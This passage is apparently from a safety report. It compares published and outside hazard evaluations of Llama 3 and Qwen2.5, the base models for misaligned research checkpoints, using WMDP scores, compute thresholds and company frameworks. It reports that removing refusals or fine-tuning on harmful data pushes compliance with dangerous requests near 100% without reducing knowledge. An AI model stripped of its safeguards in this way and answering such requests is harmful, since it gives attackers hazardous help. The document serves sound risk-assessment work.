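The inference is fairly safe for the 8B model. In Meta's benchmark table, it scores below the 405B model on all nine tests, including 72.6% against 89.0% on writing short programs and 31.8% against 49.0% on graduate-level science questions. If the 405B model couldn't complete a high-risk step of the attack, the 8B model very probably couldn't either. But capability doesn't always increase with size. In the phishing test, the automated judge ranked the 70B model above the 405B model.

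Llama 3.3 70B is a harder case, and it matters because Sheshadri and colleagues built all 56 of their main checkpoints from it. Meta released it in December 2024, more than four months after the hazard tests. Its model card, *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct*, is a public description of the model and how Meta tested it. In the section on severe risks, Meta describes the chemical and biological trial, the hacking trial and the autonomous attack as tests of the "Llama 3 family". That section gives no results for Llama 3.3 and doesn't mention repeating any of the tests on it, so Meta seems to have carried over its findings from July 2024.

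The best argument for doing so is that the two 70B models are closely related. The page with the model card lists Llama 3.1 70B as the base model of Llama 3.3, which suggests they differ mainly in the later stages of training. Both score 86.0% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. If hazardous biological knowledge comes mostly from the early stages of training, Llama 3.3 probably has about as much of it as its predecessor.

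But the later training improved skills that could be useful for hacking. The following scores come from Meta's table.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.0 | 86.0 | 88.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 48.0 | 50.5 | 49.0 |
| Writing short programs (HumanEval) | 80.5 | 88.4 | 89.0 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 68.0 | 77.0 | 73.8 |
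| Following instructions (IFEval) | 87.5 | 92.1 | 88.6 |
| Using tools (BFCL v2) | 77.5 | 77.3 | 81.1 |

Llama 3.3 70B writes short programs almost as well as the 405B model, so the 405B results are probably the better guide to its hacking ability. They are an imperfect guide, because Llama 3.3 outperforms the 405B model at mathematics and following instructions, and none of these benchmarks measures hacking directly. The comparison makes it unlikely that Llama 3.3 is much more dangerous than the 405B model, but it cannot replace a hacking test of Llama 3.3, especially since the 405B results are themselves uncertain.

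In the model card, Meta warns that its testing could not cover every scenario and tells developers to do their own safety tests before deploying an application of the model. It is unclear whether this advice applies to misalignment researchers, who rarely deploy anything but change the model's behaviour far more than most applications do.

### Whether Meta used a defined threshold

After the attack-planning trial, Meta described the chemical and biological risk of releasing Llama 3 as low, and Wan and colleagues also describe the risk of autonomous attacks on computer networks as "low". Neither assessment cites a published threshold for a higher rating.

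Meta (2025) introduced such thresholds in its *Frontier AI Framework*, which it published in February 2025, over six months after Llama 3.1 and two months after Llama 3.3. The framework lists catastrophic outcomes and describes threat scenarios that could lead to them. It then assigns a model to one of three levels:

- **Moderate:** the model would not provide significant uplift towards carrying out a threat scenario. Meta can release it.
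- **High:** the model provides significant uplift but does not make it possible to carry out a scenario. Meta will not release it unless safeguards reduce the risk to moderate.
- **Critical:** the model would make it possible to carry out a scenario that would not happen without it, and Meta cannot reduce the risk. Meta stops development.

The framework applies to "forthcoming" models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Meta reserves the right to re-evaluate certain models when it revises the framework, but it doesn't appear to have published such an assessment of any Llama 3 model. "Low risk" was therefore an expert judgement made without a published threshold, although Meta may have had an internal one.

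Even if Meta had applied the framework, the result would have depended heavily on judgement. Meta says evaluation science cannot yet provide definitive numerical measures of uplift, so senior staff decide what counts as significant after consulting experts. The framework has no equivalent of Gupta and colleagues' 10% threshold.

Llama 3 would probably have counted as moderate under the framework. One of the framework's cyber scenarios is the automated takeover of a fully patched corporate network with excellent security, and Llama 3 is far from capable of this, since it struggles with a server even when it already has the password. The high level is harder to rule out because it depends on whether the model provides significant uplift, and neither of Meta's trials with people settles that. The chemical and biological trial at least tested people with a relevant level of skill, since one of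 the framework's scenarios involves small groups with low or moderate skill.

In April 2026, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced the earlier document. It covers new or substantially modified models that are either unusually capable in a hazardous area or took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Llama 3 falls well short of the second criterion. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Meta trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives

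6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 operations,

or about a sixteenth of the threshold. With the same amount of data, a 405B model would need about 3.6 × 10^25, which is still only about a third of it. The small amount of training that produces a misaligned checkpoint hardly changes these figures.

Meta also promised a public report on the risks of each model the new framework covers. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced one for Muse Spark, a newer model, which Meta tested before and after adding safeguards. The announcement doesn't mention Llama 3.

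Under its new framework, Meta commits to assessing a model with "maximum elicitation in mind", including the scaffolding and tools available in the planned deployment. The 2024 autonomous attack test used a simple agent and no advanced prompting, so it would not meet that standard. If Meta makes only minor changes to a model, such as light fine-tuning, it presumes that the original's risk level still applies. Researchers might want to apply the same reasoning to a checkpoint trained from Llama 3, but Meta has never published a risk level for the original models under either framework.

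## What Alibaba published about the hazards of Qwen2.5

Alibaba's main documents on the Qwen2.5 models used in misalignment experiments are two technical reports, one on the general models and one on the programming models. Neither report's main text describes a test of whether the models could help with a cyberattack or a chemical or biological weapon, or act dangerously on their own. The reports also don't give Alibaba's own conclusion about whether the models have these capabilities. Alibaba trained the general models to avoid harmful answers, but neither report measures how well this worked in the released models.

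### The report on the general models

Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes seven sizes of open-weight model, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. It discusses safety mainly in its account of reinforcement learning, a late stage of training. In this stage, the model writes several answers to each question, a separate reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

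To build the reward model, people and automated systems compared pairs of answers using six criteria: truthfulness, helpfulness, conciseness, relevance, harmlessness and debiasing. Harmlessness meant avoiding "any content that could lead to illegal, immoral, or harmful behavior". Debiasing meant treating subjects such as gender, race, nationality and politics fairly. These criteria are the closest the report comes to a safety policy. The team doesn't say how many of the training questions were dangerous requests, or whether any concerned weapons or hacking.

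The report gives safety scores only for the reward model. On the safety part of RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers, it scored 92.7%, while three competing reward models scored between 91.5% and 95.1%. On the harmlessness part of another benchmark, RMB, it scored 73.9% when choosing between two answers and 56.4% in a stricter version with more answers. The best competitor scored 80.8% and 67.0%.

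Even if a reward model recognises harmful answers, the chat model trained with it may still give them. The Qwen team similarly warns that scores on reward-model benchmarks do not accurately predict how well the resulting chat model performs.

The three tests that the report lists under "Alignment Tasks" measure how well the chat models follow instructions and how much judges like their answers. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct did well on them, but a model that complied with every dangerous request could do equally well. Alibaba also tested the base models (those without instruction tuning) on TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions, a problem that has little to do with severe harm.

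Alibaba's choice of training data may have increased Qwen2.5's hazardous knowledge. The team reduced the share of text from online shopping, social media and entertainment, and increased the share from technology, science and academic research. They describe filtering for quality but don't mention removing hazardous material. The additional scientific text probably gave Qwen2.5 more knowledge of biology and chemistry, some of which could be misused, though only a test could show how much.

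Alibaba published more about safety for the previous generation. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) tested three models in several languages with prompts that tend to get past a model's refusals. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses.

| Type of request | Qwen2-72B-Instruct | GPT-4 | Mixtral 8x22B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal behaviour | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.87 |
| Fraud | 2.41 | 3.40 | 8.49 |
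| Pornography | 22.91 | 23.63 | 33.82 |
| Privacy | 2.47 | 3.37 | 15.03 |

The Qwen team commented that Qwen2 still had much room to become safer, especially on pornography. The main text of the Qwen2.5 report has no comparable safety test. The Qwen2 results are a poor substitute because Alibaba changed both the data and the later stages of training between the two generations, and because they measure the model's propensity to answer rather than its capability.

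### The report on the programming models

Betley and colleagues trained their best-known open-weight model from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, so the report on the coding models matters as much here as the general Qwen2.5 report. In *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report*, Hui, Yang and colleagues (2024) say they trained Qwen2.5 on another 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code, and then taught the models to follow programming instructions.

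Alibaba's criteria for the instruction data do not include harmlessness. Alibaba used a checklist to score each example on criteria such as whether the answer was consistent with the question, whether the code was correct and readable, and whether a student could learn from it. In a later stage, the model was trained to prefer some answers over others. For self-contained problems, the preferred answers were those with code that passed automated tests. For the rest, a language model judged the answers.

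Hui and colleagues mixed what they call "common data" into this later stage without describing it. That data may have included examples of refusals, so the report doesn't show that the programming models had no safety training, even though the published criteria were about good code.

The tests covered writing, completing, understanding and editing code, querying databases, mathematics and general knowledge. None required a model to find or exploit a security flaw in someone else's software. None measured how often the models write insecure code by accident, which would have been a useful baseline for Betley and colleagues.

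The main text of these two reports contains no hazard tests. This finding does not cover Alibaba's model cards and blog posts.

### What the general benchmarks suggest

Both reports contain many scores for general ability, which can't replace a hazard test but help show whether one would have been worthwhile. The table gives the Qwen team's results for instruction-tuned models, including three Llama models that Alibaba used for comparison.

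| Model | Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | Mathematics (MATH) | Short programs (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.7 | 30.3 | 65.9 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.3 | 36.4 | 75.5 | 84.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 63.7 | 45.5 | 80.0 | 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 69.0 | 49.5 | 83.1 | 88.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 62.3 | 41.8 | 76.4 | 92.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.1 | 49.0 | 83.1 | 86.6 |
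| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 32.8 | 51.9 | 72.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.4 | 46.7 | 68.0 | 80.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.3 | 51.1 | 73.8 | 89.0 |

Qwen2.5-32B beats Llama 3.1 70B on all four tests. It comes close to the 405B model on three of them and clearly beats it in mathematics. Meta considered both Llama models capable enough to test for hazards. By that standard, Qwen2.5-32B should have been tested for hazards too, even though it has less than a tenth as many parameters as the 405B model.

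The similar scores don't justify applying Meta's "low risk" finding to Qwen2.5-32B. Two models can have the same average on science questions and differ on the few subjects that matter for a weapon. Meta also gave its models tools and documents in the chemical and biological trial, and the table doesn't show how well Qwen2.5 would use them.

Qwen2.5-Coder-32B is better at writing short programs than the other 32B model, but its science score is almost eight points lower. Betley and colleagues trained misaligned checkpoints from both. If these scores are any guide, the Coder checkpoint would be the greater concern for hacking, and the other checkpoint would be the greater concern for biology and chemistry.

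### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"Alibaba did not test Qwen2.5 for hazards" could mean any of the following:

- **No test was run.** Nobody at Alibaba measured the hazard.
- **No test was published.** Alibaba may have measured it, but outsiders can't see the result.
- **No verdict was given.** Alibaba never stated how hazardous it considers the model.

Documents can support the second and third claims but not the first, because companies run many tests that they never publish. Alibaba had already built a refusal test for Qwen2, and it would be surprising if nobody had reused it for Qwen2.5. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have also required companies that offer chatbots to the public in China to carry out safety assessments, which focus on prohibited content. Alibaba therefore probably tested what its own Qwen services would say. There is much less reason to think it tested whether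 the models could help with hacking or weapons.

The Qwen2 report gives rates of harmful responses but no judgement of how dangerous the model is. Meta, by contrast, seems to have carried its findings over to Llama 3.3 without new tests.

Whether silence should worry anyone depends on how often a company tests. Suppose a company tests one in five of its models, publishes every reassuring result and hides every alarming one. It would then be silent about all of its hazardous models and 80% of the others. Silence multiplies the odds that a model is hazardous by

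1 / 0.8 = 1.25.

Someone who started with a 10% probability that the model was hazardous would raise it to about 12%. If the company tested four in five of its models, the factor would be 1 / 0.2 = 5, and the probability would rise to about 36%. These invented numbers illustrate why silence from a company that rarely publishes hazard tests is weak evidence. Alibaba's silence gives little reason to think Qwen2.5 is especially dangerous, and no reason to think it is safe.

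Outside researchers can assess some of Qwen2.5's hazards themselves because the weights are public. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) reports WMDP scores for Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Such work can substitute for a missing test, but not for Alibaba's own judgment of the models' hazards.

### Outside audits and the change with Qwen3

Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*, part of a December 2025 audit of how much AI companies disclose about their models, relies largely on the technical report for Qwen3, the generation after Qwen2.5. The first 16 indicators concern training data, and Alibaba scored on three of them, for naming the models that generated synthetic data, explaining what that data was for, and stating the total amount of training data. It received no points for the indicators on web crawling, licensed data, or how it processed the data.

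This is only indirect evidence about Qwen2.5, because it covers a later model and a company could meet all 16 of these indicators without running any hazard tests. But it shows that Alibaba's reports lacked detail on topics other than hazards, and for more than one generation of models.

The audit also quotes a passage saying that Alibaba labelled more than 30 trillion tokens of Qwen3's training text by educational value, subject and safety, so that it could filter and combine the text more effectively. The Qwen2.5 report mentions no safety labels, so they may be new. If Alibaba used them to remove hazardous material, Qwen3 might know less about dangerous subjects than its general ability suggests. But "safety" could just as well refer to pornography or insults, and Stanford CRFM awarded no point for the passage because Alibaba did not describe its specific methods.

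Alibaba also released a content filter, described in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). It classifies a user's request or a model's answer as safe, unsafe or controversial, where "controversial" means that the harm depends on context. As with Meta's Llama Guard 3, anyone running the model's weights can do so without the filter.

Alibaba therefore did more to address harmful content in Qwen3 than its report describes for Qwen2.5. But both changes concern what a model reads or writes, and neither measures how much the model could help an attacker.

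### Why no law required a hazard test

The European Union's AI Act contains the clearest legal requirement to test general-purpose models for severe risks. Under the Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and its developer must then evaluate it, including with adversarial tests, and assess and reduce any severe risks. These duties began in August 2025, almost a year after Alibaba released Qwen2.5, and developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

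Even without the late start, Qwen2.5 would probably have fallen below the threshold. The largest open model has 72.7 billion parameters, according to Novita AI's *qwen/qwen-2.5-72b-instruct*, a page from a company that hosts it. Alibaba gives 18 trillion tokens as the size of the training data. With the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token, that gives

6 × (72.7 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) ≈ 7.9 × 10^24 operations.

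The next table applies the same method to the starting models. It uses rounded parameter counts for the smaller Qwen models and assumes that Alibaba trained each size on all 18 trillion tokens. For the programming model, it adds the further 5.5 trillion tokens.

| Model | Estimated training operations | Compared with the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.2 × 10^23 | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 × 10^23 | 8% |
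| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.5 × 10^24 | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.5 × 10^24 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 4.5 × 10^24 | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 79% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.6 × 10^25 | 364% |

The estimate for the 72B model is close enough to the threshold that the omissions matter. Alibaba fine-tuned the model on two passes through about a million examples of at most 32,768 tokens each, which adds no more than about 66 billion tokens, or 0.4% of the main training data. The report doesn't give enough detail to estimate how much reinforcement learning adds.

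Preparing the data could have added more computation. Alibaba used Qwen2 models to score the training text for quality, and running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token. Scoring all 18 trillion tokens with a 72B model would have added about 2.6 × 10^24 operations and brought the total to just over 10^25. The report doesn't give the size of the scoring models, and a smaller one would have needed much less computation. It is also unclear whether this kind of work would count towards the threshold. None of this affects the 32B models, the largest Qwen2.5 models in the misalignment experiments described earlier.

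Falling below the EU's training-compute threshold is not evidence that a model is safe. The EU chose training compute because it is easy to measure before anyone has tested the model, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. Compute doesn't reliably indicate how the two families differ in capability. Llama 3.1 405B took more than ten times as much compute to train as Qwen2.5-32B, yet their general scores are similar.

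No EU duty applied to either company in 2024, so the law doesn't explain why Meta published hazard tests and Alibaba did not. Meta also tested its 70B model, which is below the threshold, as well as the 405B. Voluntary promises may partly explain the difference. In May 2024, Meta and other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, promising to assess their most advanced models for severe risks. Alibaba did not sign. It joined other Chinese companies in a separate set of voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, three months after Qwen2.5's release.

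## Question sets on hazardous knowledge given to both families by outside researchers

Alibaba's two main reports contain no hazard tests of Qwen2.5, but outside researchers have given the same questions to both families. The broadest comparison is *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, a July 2025 study from the safety research organisation FAR.AI. It tests 11 instruction-tuned models, from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Llama 3.1 405B, on WMDP, the public multiple-choice test on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

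Every model with at least 7 billion parameters answered 73% or more of the biology questions correctly, and removing a model's refusals barely changed its score. These models clearly have a lot of relevant knowledge, but how dangerous that makes them is much less certain, partly because some of them match much newer open models on the chemistry questions.

### How experts built WMDP

Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), at a cost of over $200,000. They first listed the stages of an attack, which for a biological weapon were planning, design, building and testing. They then wrote four-option questions that an attacker might need to answer at each stage. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

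A public test can't include the most dangerous information, so the questions cover knowledge that leads up to it, is closely related to it, or forms one part of it. One sample question is whether a well-known chemical agent is a solid, liquid or gas at room temperature. The team dropped questions that experts flagged as too sensitive. Two more experts reviewed each biology and chemistry question, and the team also checked the set against US export controls.

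An early version of *The WMDP Benchmark* had 4,157 questions, of which 1,520 were on biology, 412 on chemistry and 2,225 on cybersecurity. Almost two-thirds of the cybersecurity questions were about finding weaknesses in software and building tools to exploit them, often by reading code. Only 21 were about gathering information on a target. The conference version has 3,668 questions in total.

The questions don't test most of what an attacker would have to do, such as planning a sequence of steps, noticing that an experiment has failed or writing a working program. The questions on past biological weapons and bioterrorism cover many aspects of releasing an agent, but the question writers added nothing further about releasing potential pandemic pathogens because that information could be misused. Many of the biology questions come from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training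 data, so a model may have memorised an answer without understanding it.

WMDP became public in early 2024, before Alibaba released Qwen2.5, so the questions could be in Qwen2.5's training data. This is less likely for Llama 3.1 and 3.3, whose main training data ends in December 2023, according to Meta's model cards.

Some evidence suggests that scores on the public WMDP questions also reflect more sensitive knowledge of the same kind. Li, Pan and colleagues tested two models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, on 122 of the biology questions they had removed from the public set. Both models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, and after the researchers trained them to lose hazardous knowledge, scores on both sets fell together. However, the withheld questions were also multiple-choice, so these results can't show that WMDP measures practical ability.

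### Scores by model size

For each question, the FAR.AI researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to A, B, C and D as the start of its answer, and counted the most probable letter as its choice. The models did not have to write out an answer, so a model that would have refused still gets a score. The table gives the share of correct answers for each model as released. Random guessing would score 0.25.

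| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
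| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

Chemistry has only 408 questions, so a score of 0.65 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.05. The margin is about 0.02 for the other two subjects, which have well over a thousand questions each.

Scores rise with size in both families, but the gains in biology become small for the largest models. Qwen2.5-72B has more than twice as many parameters as Qwen2.5-32B but scores only 0.03 higher.

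Llama 3.3 70B scores within 0.02 of Llama 3.1 70B in every subject. This supports the assumption that Llama 3.3 has about as much hazardous knowledge as Llama 3.1, for which Meta did publish hazard tests. The two models' cybersecurity scores are almost the same even though Llama 3.3 is clearly better at writing short programs, which shows a limit of the cybersecurity questions.

General benchmarks are a poor substitute for a hazard test. Qwen2.5-32B and Llama 3.1 405B are less than two points apart on graduate-level science questions. On WMDP, they are nearly equal in cybersecurity (0.61 and 0.62), but the Llama model is 0.12 ahead in chemistry. Inferring Qwen2.5-32B's chemical knowledge from its general science score would probably lead to an overestimate.

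*The Safety Gap Toolkit* has no scores for Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-14B or Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, three of the starting models in misalignment experiments. The first two would probably score between the models closest to them in size. That would put the 3B model at 0.67 to 0.75 in biology and 0.41 to 0.53 in cybersecurity, and the 14B model at 0.75 to 0.81 in biology and 0.53 to 0.61 in cybersecurity. The Coder model's scores are harder to estimate. Its general science score is lower than that of the other 32B model, which suggests that it knows less biology and chemistry, but it could score higher or lower in cybersecurity.

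### Correcting for guessing

A raw score on four-option questions overstates what a model knows, because guessing alone earns 0.25. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. Its expected score *s* is then

*s* = *k* + (1 − *k*) / 4,

which gives

*k* = (*s* − 0.25) / 0.75.

For Qwen2.5-72B in biology, the corrected score is (0.84 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.79. The correction reduces low scores more. For example, Qwen2.5-0.5B's cybersecurity score drops from 0.34 to 0.12. The next table gives corrected scores for four of the starting models used in misalignment experiments.

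| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

These figures still don't measure exactly how much a model knows, because real guesses are rarely random. A model that could rule out two options on every question and guess between the other two would score 0.50. The formula would put its share of known answers at one third, although it knew none of them for certain. Such partial knowledge could explain how Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very weak model, gets half of the biology questions right. The correction also can't show whether a model knows more biology than chemistry, because the biology questions may be easier.

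### Removing refusals leaves the knowledge in place

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* mainly examines how much of a model's apparent safety comes from refusing to answer. The researchers compared each released model with altered versions, including one with its refusals removed and one trained on harmful conversations. They used WMDP to measure knowledge and a separate set of openly dangerous requests to measure compliance, of which 283 were on biology, 312 on chemistry and 516 on cybersecurity. A language model wrote these requests, and another judged whether each answer complied.

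The table gives the biology results. The researchers could not produce a satisfactory version of Qwen2.5-0.5B or Llama 3.1 405B with refusals removed, but they did train both on harmful data.

| Model | Knowledge: released | Knowledge: refusals removed | Knowledge: harmful data | Compliance: released | Compliance: refusals removed | Compliance: harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
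| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.85 | – | 0.85 | 0.03 | – | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.51 | – | 0.45 | 0.74 | – | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

Except in Qwen2.5-0.5B, neither of these alterations changed the knowledge score in any subject by more than 0.02. Compliance rose sharply in all the larger models. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, went from refusing nearly every dangerous biology request to complying with nearly all of them. The safety training in these models therefore suppressed dangerous answers without removing the knowledge behind them.

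Qwen2.5-0.5B is an exception because it already complied with 74% of the dangerous biology requests before training on harmful data. The training made it both less knowledgeable and less compliant. A model this small may have become worse at answering anything.

Harmless training data also weakened refusals. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 74% of the dangerous biology requests after a short training run on such data and 86% after a long one. The long run sometimes reduced knowledge as well. The WMDP cybersecurity score fell from 0.61 to 0.53 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.63 to 0.54 in Qwen2.5-72B. Removing refusals or training briefly on harmful data mostly did not change WMDP scores noticeably, so whether a misaligned checkpoint keeps its starting model's knowledge depends partly on how its creators trained it.

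Some kinds of damage also don't show up in multiple-choice scores. The researchers asked each model 100 harmless trivia questions and had a language model grade the written answers. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.93 as released and 0.92 with its refusals removed, but only 0.70 after training on harmful data, even though its WMDP scores had hardly changed. The equivalent drop for Qwen2.5-32B was smaller, from 0.95 to 0.88.

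### How often the released Qwen2.5 models complied

The study also partly fills a gap in Alibaba's reporting by measuring how often the released Qwen2.5 models refuse. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* says in its main text that original models typically comply with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests. This is true of most of the Llama models, but not of the 70B ones or any of the Qwen models. Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B complied with about 20% of the dangerous requests in each subject, and Qwen2.5-1.5B complied with 75% of those in biology.

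The study cites Alibaba's Qwen2.5 report for a short test that found low compliance with requests about crime, fraud, pornography and privacy. The citation is probably a mistake, because those categories match the test in the Qwen2 report. Either way, such a test provides little evidence of how Qwen2.5 responds to requests about weapons.

The researchers multiplied knowledge by compliance and called the result "effective dangerous capabilities". If compliance and knowledge were independent, this would estimate how often a model both answers and gets the answer right. For Qwen2.5-32B in biology, the result is 0.81 × 0.20 = 0.16 as released and 0.82 × 0.95 = 0.78 after training on harmful data. They call the difference of 0.62 the safety gap.

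The researchers conclude that the gap widens as models grow, which is true across the whole range of sizes but not at every step. After training on harmful data, the gap in biology is 0.53 for Llama 3.1 8B but 0.49 for Llama 3.3 70B, because the 70B model already complied more often when Meta released it. For Qwen2.5, the gap is 0.62 at 32B and 0.60 at 72B. The combined measure is more consistent, with larger altered models generally scoring higher.

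Their argument against testing only the released version is stronger. As released, Qwen2.5-1.5B has a combined biology score of 0.50 and Qwen2.5-72B has 0.18, so the smaller model ranks as nearly three times as dangerous just because it refuses less. After training on harmful data, the order reverses, with 0.53 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one. Anyone with the weights can do this training, so the second ranking is the better guide to what a determined user could get from the models.

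The combined numbers are less reliable. The WMDP questions are harmless, and a model may answer dangerous requests less accurately, which would make the combined numbers too high. They also include lucky guesses. Llama 3.2 1B scores 0.35 × 0.60 = 0.21 in cybersecurity after training on harmful data, but correcting the knowledge score for guessing reduces this to 0.08.

### What a high score implies

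Li, Pan and colleagues take a low score to mean that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but they do not treat a high score as proof that it is unsafe. They suggest following a high score with more thorough tests, such as trials with biosecurity experts.

By that standard, WMDP rules out very little for the starting models. Only the smallest models score close to chance, and only in chemistry and cybersecurity. Even Qwen2.5-3B, the smallest starting model in the misalignment experiments described earlier, probably answers about 70% of the biology questions correctly. The larger starting models all score high enough in biology to justify further testing.

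Comparing these scores with GPT-4's gives some idea of what they mean in practice. Li, Pan and colleagues measured GPT-4 at 0.82 in biology, 0.60 in chemistry and 0.52 in cybersecurity, though on the earlier version of the test. Qwen2.5-32B and Llama 3.3 70B roughly match it in biology and score at least as high in the other two subjects. OpenAI's trial with people used GPT-4 and found no statistically significant uplift. A biology score of around 0.82 is therefore compatible with little or no measurable uplift, although the trial could have missed a moderate effect.

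Much of what WMDP measures is also ordinary specialist knowledge. When Li, Pan and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B to lose its hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, the model's score on a general virology exam fell from 52% to 23%, about what guessing would score. Their method may have removed more than it needed to, but the result suggests that a model can't easily be good at virology and bad at WMDP's biology questions. A high WMDP score therefore partly reflects knowledge that students and doctors would want.

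For comparison, *Beam Model Technical Report* gives WMDP chemistry scores of 58.6% to 78.2% for a group of recent open models, using a similar scoring method.

| Model | WMDP chemistry |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 78.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 77.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64% |
| Beam | 62.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 61% |
| Lowest recent model in the comparison | 58.6% |

Qwen2.5-32B's WMDP score falls within the range of the recent models, and Llama 3.1 405B's is only about five points below the best of them. Yet the recent models are far better at programming and at long tasks with tools, so WMDP probably doesn't measure most of what has improved since 2024. The fact that Qwen2.5-32B and Beam both score about 62% therefore doesn't show that they are equally dangerous.

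The overlap also matters for marginal risk, because a checkpoint made from Qwen2.5-32B appears to add little chemical knowledge to what people can already download. Reflection describes Beam's 62.4% as "limited" capability, and several newer open models score much higher. This argument applies only to knowledge, and it depends on other developers continuing to release models at least as capable.

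### Harder tests written by experts

Biologists have since written tests that are harder to pass by recalling facts or guessing. The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and failed experiments. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects all the correct statements and no others. A random guess would be right about 7% of the time with four statements (one in 15 possible selections) and about 0.1% with ten, compared with 25% on WMDP.

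*Beam Model Technical Report* gives results for 13 recent open models on this test and three others from the same field. The expert figures are rough references because, on some of the tests, each expert answered only questions in their own specialty.

| Test | Subject | Best score among the 13 models | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, text-only questions | Virology methods and troubleshooting | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) | 21.1% |
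| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with dangerous pathogens | 61.0% (Beam) | 31% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine molecular biology | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | 33% |
| World-Class Biology | Research problems with written answers | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 14% |

None of the 13 models belongs to the Qwen2.5 or Llama 3 family. The two families' WMDP scores can't replace the missing results, since a model that recalls facts well may still be poor at working out why an experiment failed. Outscoring experts on such a test doesn't establish that a model helps in practice either. In Reflection's small trial, 17 of the 20 novices scored zero on their plans despite using Beam or Kimi K3, both of which exceed the expert reference on all four tests.

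BioLP-bench is closer to everyday laboratory problems. It gives a model a written procedure containing a mistake that would make the experiment fail, along with harmless changes the model should ignore. The model has to describe the mistake in its own words, and another language model grades the answer. The procedures cover 11 common techniques.

*Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a hazard assessment of a programming model called CWM, gives BioLP-bench scores for two successors of the models covered here. Llama 4 Maverick found the mistake in 15.9% of cases, Qwen3-Coder in 12.5%, CWM in 17.7%, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the best model in the comparison, in 25.0%. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 would probably not do much better than their successors, but this is a guess. Qwen3-Coder is a poor guide to the general Qwen2.5 models because it specialises in programming.

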